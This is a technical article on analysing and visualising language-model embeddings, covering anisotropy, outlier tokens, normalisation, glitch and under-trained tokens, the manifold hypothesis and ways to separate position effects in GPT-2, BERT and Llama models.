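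*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses the average cosine of 10,000 random pairs of vectors and the *mean-norm ratio*, which is the length of the mean vector divided by the mean length of the vectors. Both need only a few lines of code. For vectors of equal length, the ratio is roughly the square root of the average cosine, so both mainly detect a shared direction. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) compares average cosine with *IsoScore*, which uses the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix to measure how evenly the variance is spread across directions. A score of 1 means it is perfectly even.

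*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) argues that anisotropy, which early work treated as a defect, follows partly from the structure of language and from how often each token occurs in training. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the embeddings of frequent tokens stayed closer to their average position during training than those of rare tokens. The pattern was much weaker in EuroBERT. The paper also cites work showing that a perfectly even space is not always compatible with clusters, so removing all the unevenness may remove the clusters too.

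### Dropping tokens and scaling to unit length

The simplest way to remove first-token outliers is to leave out the first position, as Ning and colleagues often did. In a causal model this loses little, because the hidden state there reflects no earlier text. Other outliers may remain, since full stops and line breaks can also have massive activations. In the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) found massive activations mainly at "Summer" and the first full stop. Sorting the remaining vectors by length will reveal any outliers that are left.

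If each vocabulary token goes through the model alone, the first position can't be dropped, because every vector comes from that position. Putting the same fixed token in front of each one would avoid most of the spikes, but all the hidden states would then partly reflect that token.

Dividing every vector by its length keeps only its direction. Ning and colleagues did this before plotting different layers together, because the longer vectors in later layers otherwise hid all other variation. A plot made this way does not show that vectors grow longer with depth.

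First tokens remain unusual after scaling. Sun and colleagues found that after normalisation, tokens with massive activations point in nearly the same direction regardless of the word. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, Timkey and van Schijndel measured an average cosine similarity above 0.99 between tokens at the first position, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere. Different opening words can therefore form one tight cluster that reflects only their position.

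### Centring and standardising

Ning and colleagues skipped PCA's usual centring step so that the origin would keep its place on the plot. Without centring, if the vectors share a strong common direction, the first axis will mostly show that direction, leaving only the second for differences between tokens.

Subtracting one overall mean moves every point by the same amount, so Euclidean distances stay the same and t-SNE and UMAP layouts based on them should not change. But cosines can change a lot, as in the example with the shared vector of length 10. Subtracting one overall mean also preserves the differences between layers, whereas subtracting a separate mean for each layer removes the differences between their averages. Outliers pull the mean towards themselves, so it makes sense to drop them before centring.

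Standardising goes further and divides each centred dimension by its standard deviation:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Timkey and van Schijndel compared the remedies by how well the resulting cosines matched people's judgements of word similarity. Centring alone helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where a few dimensions also had exceptionally high variance. Standardising worked best, improving the match in all but the early layers of BERT. It also made the final layers about as good as the middle ones, which earlier studies had judged better.

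The drawback of standardising is that it gives every dimension the same variance, so one that contained mostly noise counts as much as any other. The effect can be large or small. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compared similarity rankings before and after standardising. For LLaMA2, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.96 on one set of English sentences and 0.65 on another.

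A related remedy, *all-but-the-top*, subtracts the mean and removes the first few principal components. Parupudi tested removing components by correlating the cosine similarities of sentence pairs with reference similarity scores. In the nine models with concentrated variance, removing the top ten components raised the average correlation from 0.324 to 0.417, while removing ten random directions had almost no effect. In the other ten models, removing the top ten lowered the correlation by 0.014, because those components contained useful information. The step is worth taking only after checking that a few directions dominate the variance.

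### Cosine, Euclidean and other distances

The usual distances for t-SNE and UMAP are Euclidean and cosine. For vectors of length 1, the two are nearly interchangeable:

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

Ranking neighbours by cosine gives the same order as ranking them by Euclidean distance after scaling the vectors to unit length. Both methods discard length but don't correct for dominant dimensions. Parupudi found that measures based on ranks or absolute differences outperformed cosine in the models with concentrated variance, and that scaling to unit length did not reduce their advantage.

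The best of these measures raised the correlation by 0.053. It replaces each entry with its rank within the vector, so an enormous entry counts only as the largest. Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between entries, raised the correlation by 0.028. Both measures discard some information about the size of differences. They may also give t-SNE and UMAP better neighbours, but Parupudi scored sentence pairs and did not test layouts.

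Cosine distance doesn't prevent every outlier either. Ning and colleagues used it for their UMAP plots, and in some runs a few LLaMA points still landed so far away that the rest shrank into a small area. In one run, they traced some of these outliers to a full stop in a pancake recipe and to 137 formatting symbols in another text. The full stop and one of the symbols had a cosine similarity of only 0.08, but UMAP placed them almost on top of each other. Adjusting the settings for a day did not eliminate the outliers.

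### Averages and a first PCA step

Averaging reduces clutter by removing one source of variation. Averaging the hidden states at each position over many texts largely removes differences between the texts and leaves the effects of position. Averaging over positions does the reverse. Ning and colleagues fitted PCA to all the individual hidden states but often plotted only the averages.

Plots of averaged hidden states look much tidier than the data. If 128 texts vary independently, averaging over them shrinks the random scatter by a factor of about 11, the square root of 128. Two groups of averages can therefore lie well apart even though the individual hidden states overlap heavily.

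Averaging over positions also doesn't remove the effect of a long first vector. Suppose the first token's vector has length 1,000 and each of the others has length 1. In a sentence of 20 tokens, the first token contributes a vector of length 50 to the average, and the other 19 together contribute less than 1. In a sentence of 40 tokens, the first token's contribution has length 25. A plot of these averages would mostly sort sentences by their number of tokens.

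Many researchers also use PCA to shorten the vectors before plotting them. Ning and colleagues reduced LLaMA's vectors from 4,096 numbers to 512 to save memory and time, and report that this has minimal impact on the results. They measured lengths on the full vectors. The reduction is riskier when a variance threshold sets the number of components. A rule that keeps 98% of the variance would reduce each Qwen3-8B vector to two numbers before t-SNE or UMAP ran, and discard most of the information about which language the text was in.

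## What does the vocabulary look like before a sentence is read?

Plots of a model's whole table of token embeddings show groups of related words. They also show groups that share only a spelling pattern, a leading space or a similar frequency, and sometimes a clump of tokens that almost never appeared in the training data.

### Numbers and years in BERT

Rami Luisto's blog post *Visualizing BERT's context-free embeddings* applies PCA, t-SNE and UMAP to the roughly 30,000 token embeddings of BERT's cased version. The PCA plot looks vaguely like Pac-Man with a tuft of hair, and the tuft puzzled a seminar audience. An interactive plot that displays the text of each token showed that the tuft consists of numbers.

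Luisto then coloured four groups: numbers of one to four digits, other tokens made of digits, number words such as "thousand" and "fifth", and Roman numerals of more than one letter. In the t-SNE and UMAP plots the groups form clear clusters, and some have an internal order.

BERT has 304 four-digit tokens, most of them years from the past five centuries or so. In both plots the years lie along a curve, with "70s", "80s" and "90s" close to the years they refer to. Round numbers such as 1000 and 5000 are apart from the years and nearer to the three-digit numbers. The three-digit numbers split roughly by whether they begin with a 1, and the one- and two-digit numbers form another strand. Number words and Roman numerals have their own groups, although "million" and "billion" lie nearer to adjectives than "five" and "seventh" do.

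The three projections differ in how separate and how thin these groups appear. In the PCA plot, the years form only a rough, scattered line. t-SNE places the different kinds of number closer together than UMAP does, but Luisto rightly gives this little weight, since neither method preserves long distances reliably. The year curve may also look thinner than it is, because UMAP can squeeze a broad ring almost to a line, as Damrich and Hamprecht showed. PCA never moves points further apart than they really are, so the scatter in its plot is real. t-SNE and UMAP both start from nearest neighbours, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, the plots give good reason to think that years close in time have similar vectors.

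In *ModernBERT's context-free embeddings*, Rami Luisto repeated the exercise on a newer model with about 50,000 tokens. The plots again resemble Pac-Man under PCA, a round dish under t-SNE, and one large mass with small strands of numbers beside it under UMAP. They look similar even though the vocabularies differ. ModernBERT has 877 three-digit tokens to BERT's 258, but only 197 four-digit tokens, mostly years from recent centuries, especially 1930 to 2030. The round t-SNE outline is probably the least informative similarity, since t-SNE tends to spread any large dataset over a disc.

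ModernBERT's embedding table has 50,368 rows for 50,280 tokens, and Luisto wondered what the other 88 were for. They are probably padding, because developers often round a table up to a size that hardware handles efficiently, and 50,368 is a multiple of 64. Padding rows correspond to no text, so it makes sense to drop them before plotting.

A plot of fewer tokens can look tidier. Macijauskas (2024), in *Visualising large language model embeddings*, ran t-SNE on 2,000 BERT tokens from near the start of the vocabulary and highlighted clusters of months, numbers, countries, single letters and word fragments. The "countries" colour also covers "world", "state", "international" and "london", so a cluster in that colour is looser than a category of countries. Neither the letters nor the fragments share a meaning.

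### Meaning, spelling and frequency

In GPT-2 small, one of the most visible divisions in the vocabulary is between tokens with a leading space and tokens without one, regardless of meaning. Without centring, the first principal direction of the token embeddings runs almost exactly along their mean vector. Plotting the second direction against the third shows the two groups as large clusters.

This puts " dog" and "dog" in different clusters, even though they are the same word. The two spellings may still be close neighbours in the full space, as " to" and "to" are in the Calvin notebook's DistilGPT-2 example. PCA can therefore separate two spellings that t-SNE places side by side. Both plots would be accurate, because PCA shows the broad shape of the cloud while t-SNE shows which tokens are neighbours.

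Common tokens in GPT-2 small also tend to have shorter vectors. Entry 138 of the 768 in each vector rises with the token's frequency in a public reconstruction of the training text, and the normalisation steps before the MLPs amplify this entry in many layers. The first principal direction is also related to frequency. These three quantities agree only partly, so it isn't clear which of them the model relies on.

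A cluster of everyday words may therefore reflect how common the words are. In Luisto's UMAP plot of BERT, much of the vocabulary forms a loop with rare word fragments on one side and common words on the other. Luisto was unsure whether the loop was an artefact. Comparing tokens of similar frequency would control for the effect of frequency.

Similar groupings appear in the unembedding matrices of newer models. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, decomposed these matrices in GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B by singular value decomposition, which amounts to PCA without centring. Each of the resulting directions gives every token a score. Miyashita listed the 20 highest-scoring tokens for each of the first 30 directions and calculated the average cosine between their rows. Some of the groups were:

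| Model | Examples or description | What the tokens share | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | "Houſe", "myſelf" | Old spelling with a long s | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Korean characters | Script | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-2B | "sauvages", "actuels" | French plural adjectives | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | "Ironically", "needlessly" | Adverbs of judgement | 0.28 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Numbers | Digits | 0.28 |
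| GPT-OSS-120B | "INTERNAL", "VALID" | Capitals, technical vocabulary | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | "Colours", "Batteries" | Capitalised plural nouns | 0.10 |

The tightest groups share a script or a spelling. Cosines are best compared within one model, because models differ in anisotropy, but within Gemma the old spellings are much more tightly grouped than the adverbs of judgement. Some labels are debatable. Miyashita describes "INTERNAL" and "VALID" as formal specification vocabulary, but these tokens might be grouped only because they are in capital letters. The lists also show only the highest-scoring tokens for each direction. Because the sign of a direction is arbitrary, the 20 lowest-scoring tokens are just as relevant and could suggest a different label.

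Spelling information in the vectors can be useful, because models sometimes need to identify the letters in a token and receive only its ID. *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings* reports that a linear classifier can detect from a token's vector whether the token contains a particular letter. The post also describes experiments that altered this information inside GPT-J, an open model that shares GPT-2's vocabulary, and found that the model uses it. A grouping by spelling can therefore reflect information the model uses, though it is a mistake to read it as a grouping by meaning.

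### The tokens in the middle

Clustering the full vectors avoids the distortions of a projection. The usual method, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centres. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins describe running k-means on the token embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J in January 2023. Most clusters were at least partly coherent. But when they looked up the token nearest to each cluster's centre, they kept finding the same strange strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". These tokens usually didn't belong to the cluster whose centre they were nearest to.

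The strings turned out to be the tokens nearest to the mean of the whole vocabulary. In GPT-2 small, the average token lies 3.39 from the mean, and the nearest ones about 1.53. The middle of the full space is almost empty, but a scatter plot usually shows a dense middle, which is misleading. GPT-J is similar. *Mapping the semantic void* describes its tokens as occupying the intersection of two spherical shells in 4,096 dimensions.

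With these distances, a token near the overall mean can easily be the nearest one to a cluster's centre. Suppose the centre is a distance c from the overall mean, and this token's offset from the mean is at right angles to the line from the mean to the centre. The token is then √(c² + 1.53²) from the centre, and a typical member of the cluster is about √(3.39² − c²) from it. The token is closer than the typical member whenever c is below about 2.1, but it still belongs to another cluster if that cluster's centre is nearer.

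The same arithmetic makes these tokens near neighbours of almost every other token. Two ordinary tokens in unrelated directions from the mean are about 4.8 apart, but an ordinary token and an odd one are only about 3.7 apart. Rumbelow and Watkins found the odd tokens in the nearest-neighbour lists of almost any token they checked. This is a known problem in high-dimensional data called *hubness*. In t-SNE and UMAP, hubs can create links between unrelated tokens.

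Some of the strings also made models produce strange output. When people asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" in early 2023, it output "distribute", and it repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". A version of GPT-3 responded to other strings with evasions and insults. Such entries became known as *glitch tokens*. Rumbelow and Watkins collected 374 tokens that models could not reliably repeat, but considered only 133 truly weird. The other 241 were mostly fragments such as "bsite", which a model tends to complete to "website".

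The usual explanation is that developers build the tokeniser from one collection of text and train the model on another, often more carefully filtered. Several glitch tokens are the names of Reddit users who posted huge numbers of comments in a forum devoted to counting. These names were common enough in the first collection to get their own tokens, but they appeared in little or none of the text used to train the model.

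Glitch tokens don't always lie in the middle. Rumbelow and Watkins compared three models and also gave each one three examples of repeated strings before asking it to repeat a new one:

| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual place of glitch tokens | Nearest the mean | Farthest from the mean | Nearest the mean |
| Distance of the most extreme one | 1.53 | 3.34 | 0.06 |
| Distance of the average token | 3.39 | 1.84 | 1.00 |
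| Glitch tokens repeated correctly | 18 of 85 | 43 of 85 | 17 of 85 |
| English words repeated correctly | 82 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

They suggested that closeness to the mean might make a token harder to repeat. Three models are too few to support this, especially because GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-2 small in size.

### Shared and separate matrices

The GPT-2 pattern may not show how the model represents its input, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to look up tokens and to score them as predictions, so both uses shape each row. For a token that never occurs in the training text, the training signal comes only from scoring.

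In each prediction, the training signal for the unembedding row w of a token is

gradient = (p − y) h

where h is the final hidden state, p is the probability the model gave to the token, and y is 1 if the token really came next and 0 otherwise. Training moves w a small step against this gradient. For a token that never occurs, y is always 0, so every step moves w away from h. All such tokens receive similar pushes, because the h vectors are the same for all of them. Their rows can end up close together without any similarity in meaning, simply because the model learned never to predict them.

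In a model with separate input and output matrices, the input row of a token that never appears in training receives no gradient. The row keeps its starting values, or shrinks if the developers apply *weight decay*, which pulls parameters towards zero during training. GPT-J has separate matrices, and its glitch tokens lie 0.06 from the mean embedding, compared with 1.00 for the average token. This is consistent with their rows having kept small starting values.

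The objection therefore changes the explanation for GPT-2, but the pattern isn't limited to models with shared matrices. Sharing also can't fully explain the pattern, since GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL both use a shared matrix but have their glitch tokens at opposite extremes. Rumbelow and Watkins suspect that different starting values explain this difference.

A shared matrix may also help to explain why a model replaces one string with another. Suppose GPT-2 passed a token's vector u straight to the unembedding matrix, without any blocks in between. It would predict the same token only if no other row v had a larger dot product with u. Another token wins if

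‖v‖ cos(u, v) > ‖u‖

For example, if u has length 3, v has length 4 and their cosine is 0.8, then u's dot product with v is 9.6, while its dot product with itself is only 9. Nearly all GPT-2 tokens score highest with themselves, but some glitch tokens score higher with a longer vector in almost the same direction. The real model has transformer blocks between the embedding and the output, so this is only a plausible part of the explanation for answers like "distribute".

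### Finding under-trained tokens

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned these observations into a systematic search. If a model uses the same matrix for input and output, they average the rows of tokens known to be unused and look for other tokens whose rows point in a similar direction. If the matrices are separate, they look for input rows with an unusually small norm. They then prompt the model to repeat the suspicious tokens, because an odd vector alone doesn't prove that a token causes trouble. *Fishing for Magikarp* reports that severely under-trained tokens typically make up about 0.1 to 1% of a vocabulary.

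*Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes three other detection methods. GlitchHunter builds a graph of token embeddings and repeatedly picks out suspicious clusters. GlitchProber looks for abnormal attention patterns and values in the middle layers, and GlitchMiner searches for tokens that make the model's prediction highly uncertain.

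The choice of tokeniser can also prevent some under-trained tokens. *MUTANT* (2025) trained two small models on the same text, each with a shared matrix. One tokeniser used ordinary word fragments throughout, while the other reserved the last 10% of its vocabulary for sequences of several words. To find under-trained tokens, it added dummy tokens that never occurred in the text and looked for the real tokens closest to their average embedding. The model with the multi-word tokeniser had far fewer under-trained tokens.

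Row length is not a reliable sign in every model. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) reports that about 936 tokens in OpenAI's open-weight model had very short input rows, probably because training never used them. But words in Abkhaz and phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites had some of the longest rows, far from the mean, and many of these also confused the models. GPT-5, which uses the same tokeniser, answered with a Malayalam word when asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population". A reader of the post objected that many things affect vector length, and that the weight-decay explanation holds only if the model has separate matrices.

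Glitch tokens remain common in 2026, at least by a broad definition. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. Each model failed at least one task on between 11.9% and 19.5% of its tokens. Many of these failures probably reflect weak spelling or counting rather than under-trained tokens, since Llama-3.1-8B failed on 17.2% of its vocabulary and Llama-3.1-70B, which has the same vocabulary, failed on 12.4%.

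Tang and colleagues also found strong evidence that the choice of token matters. Without changing the model, they replaced each glitch token with smaller tokens that spell the same text, for example by splitting "fortawesome" into pieces. They searched for the best replacement for each token and fixed 85% of the glitch tokens on average. Because the text stayed the same, the original tokens must have caused those failures.

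### Do token embeddings lie on a smooth surface?

A glitch token is an extreme case of a vector with unusual surroundings. A broader question is whether the vocabulary forms a smooth surface. Many methods assume that high-dimensional data lie on or near a *manifold*, a surface that looks flat at close range and has the same number of dimensions everywhere. For example, a sheet of paper is still two-dimensional when it is rolled up in three-dimensional space.

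Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested this by counting neighbours. Around a chosen token, they count how many tokens lie within a distance r and watch how the count N grows as r increases. If tokens are spread evenly over a flat surface with d dimensions, then

N(r) ≈ C rᵈ, so log N ≈ d log r + log C

Doubling the radius r around a point doubles the number of points N within it if they lie along a line, and quadruples N if they lie on a sheet. The slope of log N against log r is the local number of dimensions.

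For a smooth surface, the slope should stay constant as long as the radius is small compared with the surface's bends. The test rejects the hypothesis that the surface around a token is smooth if the slope changes more than chance would explain, at a threshold of p = 0.001.

Robinson and colleagues also tested a looser structure called a *fibre bundle*, which allows for some thickness. On a long, narrow strip, for example, the count inside a small circle grows with the square of the radius. Once the circle is wider than the strip, the count can grow only along the strip's length, so the slope falls from about 2 to about 1. In a fibre bundle, the slope may fall as the radius grows but may not rise, so the test rejects this structure too if the slope rises significantly.

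Three GPT-2 tokens illustrate the calculation, although none passes the strict threshold. The curve for "#" has a steady slope of about 53. The curve for "¢" bends at a radius of about 3.9. The curve for "$" bends at 3.8 and again at 4.0, where the slope rises.

The main results cover the input embeddings of four models:

| | GPT-2 | Llemma-7B | Mistral-7B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 50,257 | 32,016 | 32,016 | 50,254 |
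| Tokens that reject a smooth surface | 68 | 33 | 40 | 54 |
| Reject a fibre bundle, smaller radii | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reject a fibre bundle, larger radii | 7 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Median dimension, smaller radii | 389 | 4,096 | 48 | 108 |
| Median dimension, larger radii | 14 | 11 | 6 | 5 |

Robinson and colleagues' tests reject the hypothesis of a smooth surface around some tokens in every model, and the hypothesis of a fibre bundle around some tokens in every model except Pythia. They also point out that the local dimension varies widely within each model. In GPT-2, at smaller radii, the estimated dimension is 20 or less for a quarter of the tokens and 531 or more for another quarter. A single smooth surface would have the same dimension everywhere.

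The number of rejections is close to what chance alone would give at a threshold of one in a thousand, which is about 50 each in GPT-2 and Pythia, with their roughly 50,000 tokens, and 32 each in the other two models. The paper states that its smallest p-values account for multiple testing. If this correction applies to every token, the counts are valid. Otherwise, most of the rejections could be false alarms, although the strongest are still hard to attribute to chance.

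The larger dimension estimates are also hard to interpret. At a slope of 389, the token count would grow from one to GPT-2's entire vocabulary while the radius increased by less than 3%. Such estimates may mainly reflect how distances between high-dimensional vectors are often nearly equal. Llemma's median of 4,096 is the number of entries in each vector.

A rejection at a token could mean that the surface has a sharp point there, or that it is smooth but too tightly curved for the radii tested. Robinson and colleagues chose the largest radius by inspecting the curves for a random sample of tokens, and they acknowledge that the proper limit is hard to estimate.

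They suspect that words with several meanings cause some of the irregularities. "Monitor" and "affect", for example, can each be a noun or a verb, and the fragment "aunder" is part of "launder", which can refer to clothes or money. But many ordinary English words have several meanings, so a few examples can't establish the link. Comparing Llemma with Mistral is more informative, because the two models have identical vocabularies but different irregular tokens. The irregularities must therefore depend partly on training.

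The result matters for UMAP because its derivation assumes that the data lie on a smooth surface. UMAP produces a layout whether or not they do, so a smooth curve in the layout is no evidence of a smooth surface in the model. Even without a smooth surface, UMAP can still build its network of nearest neighbours, and the year tokens in BERT can still be close to one another. The result casts most doubt on inferences that treat the space between tokens as meaningful, such as those based on measuring distance along a supposed surface or interpolating from one token to another. PCA doesn't need a smooth surface, but its axes can't show where the local dimension changes.

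Robinson and colleagues also predict that prompts containing irregular tokens will produce less stable answers. They prove that, under certain conditions, irregularities in the token embeddings carry through a typical transformer to its output. Their experiments measured only the embedding tables and did not test the prediction about answers.

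## How can the effect of word position be separated out?

In GPT-2, a word that occurs at positions 3 and 30 of a text enters the first block as two different vectors. If e is the token embedding of " bank", they are

x₃ = e + p₃

x₃₀ = e + p₃₀

where p₃ and p₃₀ are position embeddings. The difference between them, p₃₀ − p₃, has nothing to do with the word and would be the same for " river". A plot of such sums therefore mixes differences between words with differences between places, and the projection method affects which of the two stands out.

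Suppose the token embeddings in a sample have a total variance of 10, spread evenly over 500 directions, and the position embeddings have a total variance of 1, with 90% of it spread evenly over three directions. Each token direction then has a variance of 0.02, and each of the three position directions has 0.3. Both axes of a PCA plot would show position, and the points would line up by their place in the text, although position accounts for only 9% of the total variance. t-SNE, which depends on the distances between points, would instead put the copies of each word in their own cluster, because two copies of one word at different places are typically about 1.4 apart and two different words about 4.5.

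### The helix in GPT-2's position table

GPT-2's position embeddings are concentrated in a few directions. In GPT-2 small, three principal components capture about 90% of the variance among the 1,024 embeddings. Plotted on these three axes, the embeddings form a helix, a corkscrew-shaped curve, with neighbouring positions next to each other along it. Of four GPT-2 models from OpenAI and five trained by Stanford, all have a clear helix except GPT-2 XL, where the shape is much weaker.

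Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found that the entries vary far more within the first row of the table than within the other rows, and far less within the last. They suspect that the last row is under-trained. GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, so training provides no 1,025th token to compare with the prediction made at the last position.

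On a helix, moving forward three places takes the same turn and shift from any starting position, which could make it easy for attention to find the token three places back. A straight line has this property too, but it would need to be very long to keep 1,024 points apart. This is only a plausible explanation, and PCA tends to produce curves from any smoothly changing sequence.

Learned position embeddings are less tidy in other models. Halvdansson (2025), in *What do learned positional embeddings look like?*, trained a model with 89 million parameters on short stories. Nearby positions had similar embeddings, but the pattern was much rougher than the fixed sine and cosine waves of the original transformer. Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, trained a six-layer bidirectional model in which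 the first two components captured only 23.4% of the variance among the position embeddings.

GPT-2 small also keeps position largely apart from the words. About 30 directions capture most of its position table, and they are mainly directions in which the token embeddings vary least. The two tables even rely on mostly different entries of the 768. Adding the vectors is therefore almost like writing them side by side, and squared distances nearly add up:

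‖x − x′‖² ≈ ‖e − e′‖² + ‖p − p′‖²

The separation isn't perfect, since the position directions also overlap slightly with some of the strongest token directions.

### Position and token inside the first layer

The sum e + p has separate terms for the token and the position. Before attention, GPT-2 divides this sum by σ, the standard deviation of its entries. Because σ depends on both the token and the position, the token's term in the normalised vector, e/σ, changes slightly with position.

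Kamoda and colleagues kept σ in their formulas, where some earlier analyses had ignored it. For each attention head, they wrote the score that links the current position i to an earlier position j as six terms:

s = (eᵢᵀWeⱼ + pᵢᵀWpⱼ + pᵢᵀWeⱼ + eᵢᵀWpⱼ) / σᵢσⱼ + (bᵀeⱼ + bᵀpⱼ) / σⱼ

W and b combine the head's learned weights. Every term can be computed from the model's parameters without running any text.

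The token-only term eᵢᵀWeⱼ helps to reassemble words that the tokeniser has split. In head 7, when the current token is "iens", the two tokens in the whole vocabulary that score highest as earlier tokens are " sap" and "Al", which complete " sapiens" and "Aliens". Of the two position-only terms, bᵀpⱼ rises steadily along the text and pᵢᵀWpⱼ rises and falls in waves. Together they favour nearby tokens, whatever the words are. The two terms that mix token and position contribute little, as expected if token and position occupy separate directions.

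On real text, the position-only terms predicted head 7's attention at position 500 well. They failed to predict head 1's attention, which depends mostly on matches between tokens. The analysis covers only the first layer of GPT-2 small, the only layer whose input is simply the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding.

The directions that dominate a plot of position embeddings may not be the ones the model relies on most. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) tested how well GPT-2 copies a repeated sequence after deleting two directions from the residual stream at every layer. Deleting the top two principal directions of the position table reduced copying ability by 31.3% in GPT-2 small and 2.3% in GPT-2 medium. Deleting two directions that many attention heads share, and that carry much more information about position than about tokens, reduced it by 92.3% in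 GPT-2 small and 82.5% in GPT-2 medium.

### Removing position from the data

The simplest non-positional vector is the token's own row in the embedding table. It contains no trace of position, but no context either. (The first vector that Hugging Face's software returns for GPT-2 is not this row, since it already includes position.)

Researchers who need context can hold the position fixed, for example by choosing texts in which the word of interest is always the tenth token. At the input, the position embedding then cancels out of every comparison:

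(e + p₁₀) − (e′ + p₁₀) = e − e′

Because all the vectors share p₁₀, it doesn't affect centred PCA or Euclidean distances, but it still changes cosines. At later layers, every hidden state at least follows the same number of tokens. The drawbacks are that most of the data go unused and the results describe only one position.

The third option is to estimate the effect of position and subtract it. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, write the hidden state at position t of text c as a sum of four parts:

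h(c,t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c,t)

Here μ is the mean of all the hidden states at that layer. The position part pos(t) is the mean over all texts at position t, minus μ. The context part ctx(c) is the mean over all positions in text c, minus μ. Whatever is left is resid(c,t).

An example with two texts, two positions and a single vector entry shows what subtraction does:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Context part |
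|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 1 | 5 | −2 |
| Text B | 3 | 11 | +2 |
| Position part | −3 | +3 | μ = 5 |

Subtracting the position part leaves 4 and 2 in text A and 6 and 8 in text B. Both positions now have a mean of 5, so the average effect of position is gone. But the entry still falls from the first position to the second in text A and rises in text B. Subtraction removes only the effect that all texts share, so any effect that depends on the words remains.

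The remainder also contains most of the differences between tokens in a text, so anyone comparing words has to keep it. The right vector to plot is usually h − pos(t), because the context part alone is the same for every token in a text.

Good averages need many texts, because the random variation in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of texts. If the position effect is a tenth of the random variation in a single text, an average over 100 texts contains as much noise as signal. Subtracting that average from new texts would replace one position effect with another of similar size. Song and Zhong used 6,400 texts. The texts should also differ in layout. If they all begin with a title, the averages for the first few positions will include whatever is typical of titles. Wang avoided this by using sequences of random tokens, in which only position varies systematically,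 although hidden states for nonsense may differ from those for prose.

### How large the position part is

Song and Zhong found that the position part forms a smooth, often spiral curve at most layers of the models they studied. In GPT-2, this curve is not just the input helix carried along by the residual stream, because the first block makes the position vectors more than a hundred times larger and turns them nearly at right angles to their original directions. The curve can collapse in the last few layers.

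The next table gives their averages over layers for ordinary web text. The third column is the ratio of the size of the position part along its strongest direction to the size of the total variation along its own strongest direction. A value near 1 means that the first axis of a PCA plot probably shows mostly position. ALiBi, which BLOOM uses, lowers attention scores in proportion to the distance between two tokens.

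| Model | Position encoding | Relative size of position part | Cosine between position and context parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Learned vector, added | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| BERT | Learned vector, added | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM | ALiBi | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 | Rotary | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Position is therefore a much bigger problem in a PCA plot of GPT-2 than in one of Llama 2. Song and Zhong describe the position and context parts as nearly orthogonal in general. That fits GPT-2 and BERT, but Llama 2 has a cosine of 0.32 on Wikipedia text, above the value of about 0.1 that they expect by chance. In such a model, deleting the position directions would also delete some information about the topic, so subtracting the averages is safer.

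### Rotary encoding

According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), current models typically use rotary encoding, which acts on the queries and keys inside attention instead of adding a position vector to the residual stream. So the word " bank" enters the first block of a Llama model as the same vector at position 3 as at position 30.

Rotary encoding divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point on a plane. It rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. Suppose one pair turns by 10° per position. A query at position 30 turns by 300° and a key at position 27 by 270°, a difference of 30°. At positions 103 and 100 the difference is again 30°. In general, for a query q at position m and a key k at position n,

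(R(m)q) · (R(n)k) = q · R(n − m)k

where R(m) is the rotation for position m. The score depends on how far apart the tokens are and not on where they are in the text. Different pairs turn at different speeds, so that some respond to short distances and others to long ones.

Even so, absolute position gets into the hidden states. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, traced it to two sources. The first is the softmax in causal attention, which divides by a sum over all the tokens so far:

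a(i,j) = exp(f(i − j)) / Σ exp(f(d)), with d running from 0 to i

If all scores were equal, a token at position 3 would give each of four tokens a weight of 1/4, and a token at position 30 would give each of 31 tokens a weight of 1/31. So the two copies of " bank" begin to differ in the first block, even if the words before them are similar.

The second source is the residual stream itself, particularly the first token, whose vector depends on nothing else in the text. Ruscio and colleagues found that, with the usual start marker, the vectors at position 0 were identical across eight prompts in both Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. A plot of these vectors for either model would show a single point.

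In Llama-3.2-3B, absolute position explained an additional 0.296 of the variance in attention beyond distance alone for the first five positions, 0.080 for the next seven and 0.003 from position 200 onwards. Dropping the first dozen or so tokens should therefore remove much of the effect of position. Removing the single direction that best predicts position reduced the effect by only 3% in Llama-3.2-1B, while switching off 52 randomly chosen attention heads reduced it by 17%. These figures are for attention, and the effect of position on hidden states may fade at a different rate.

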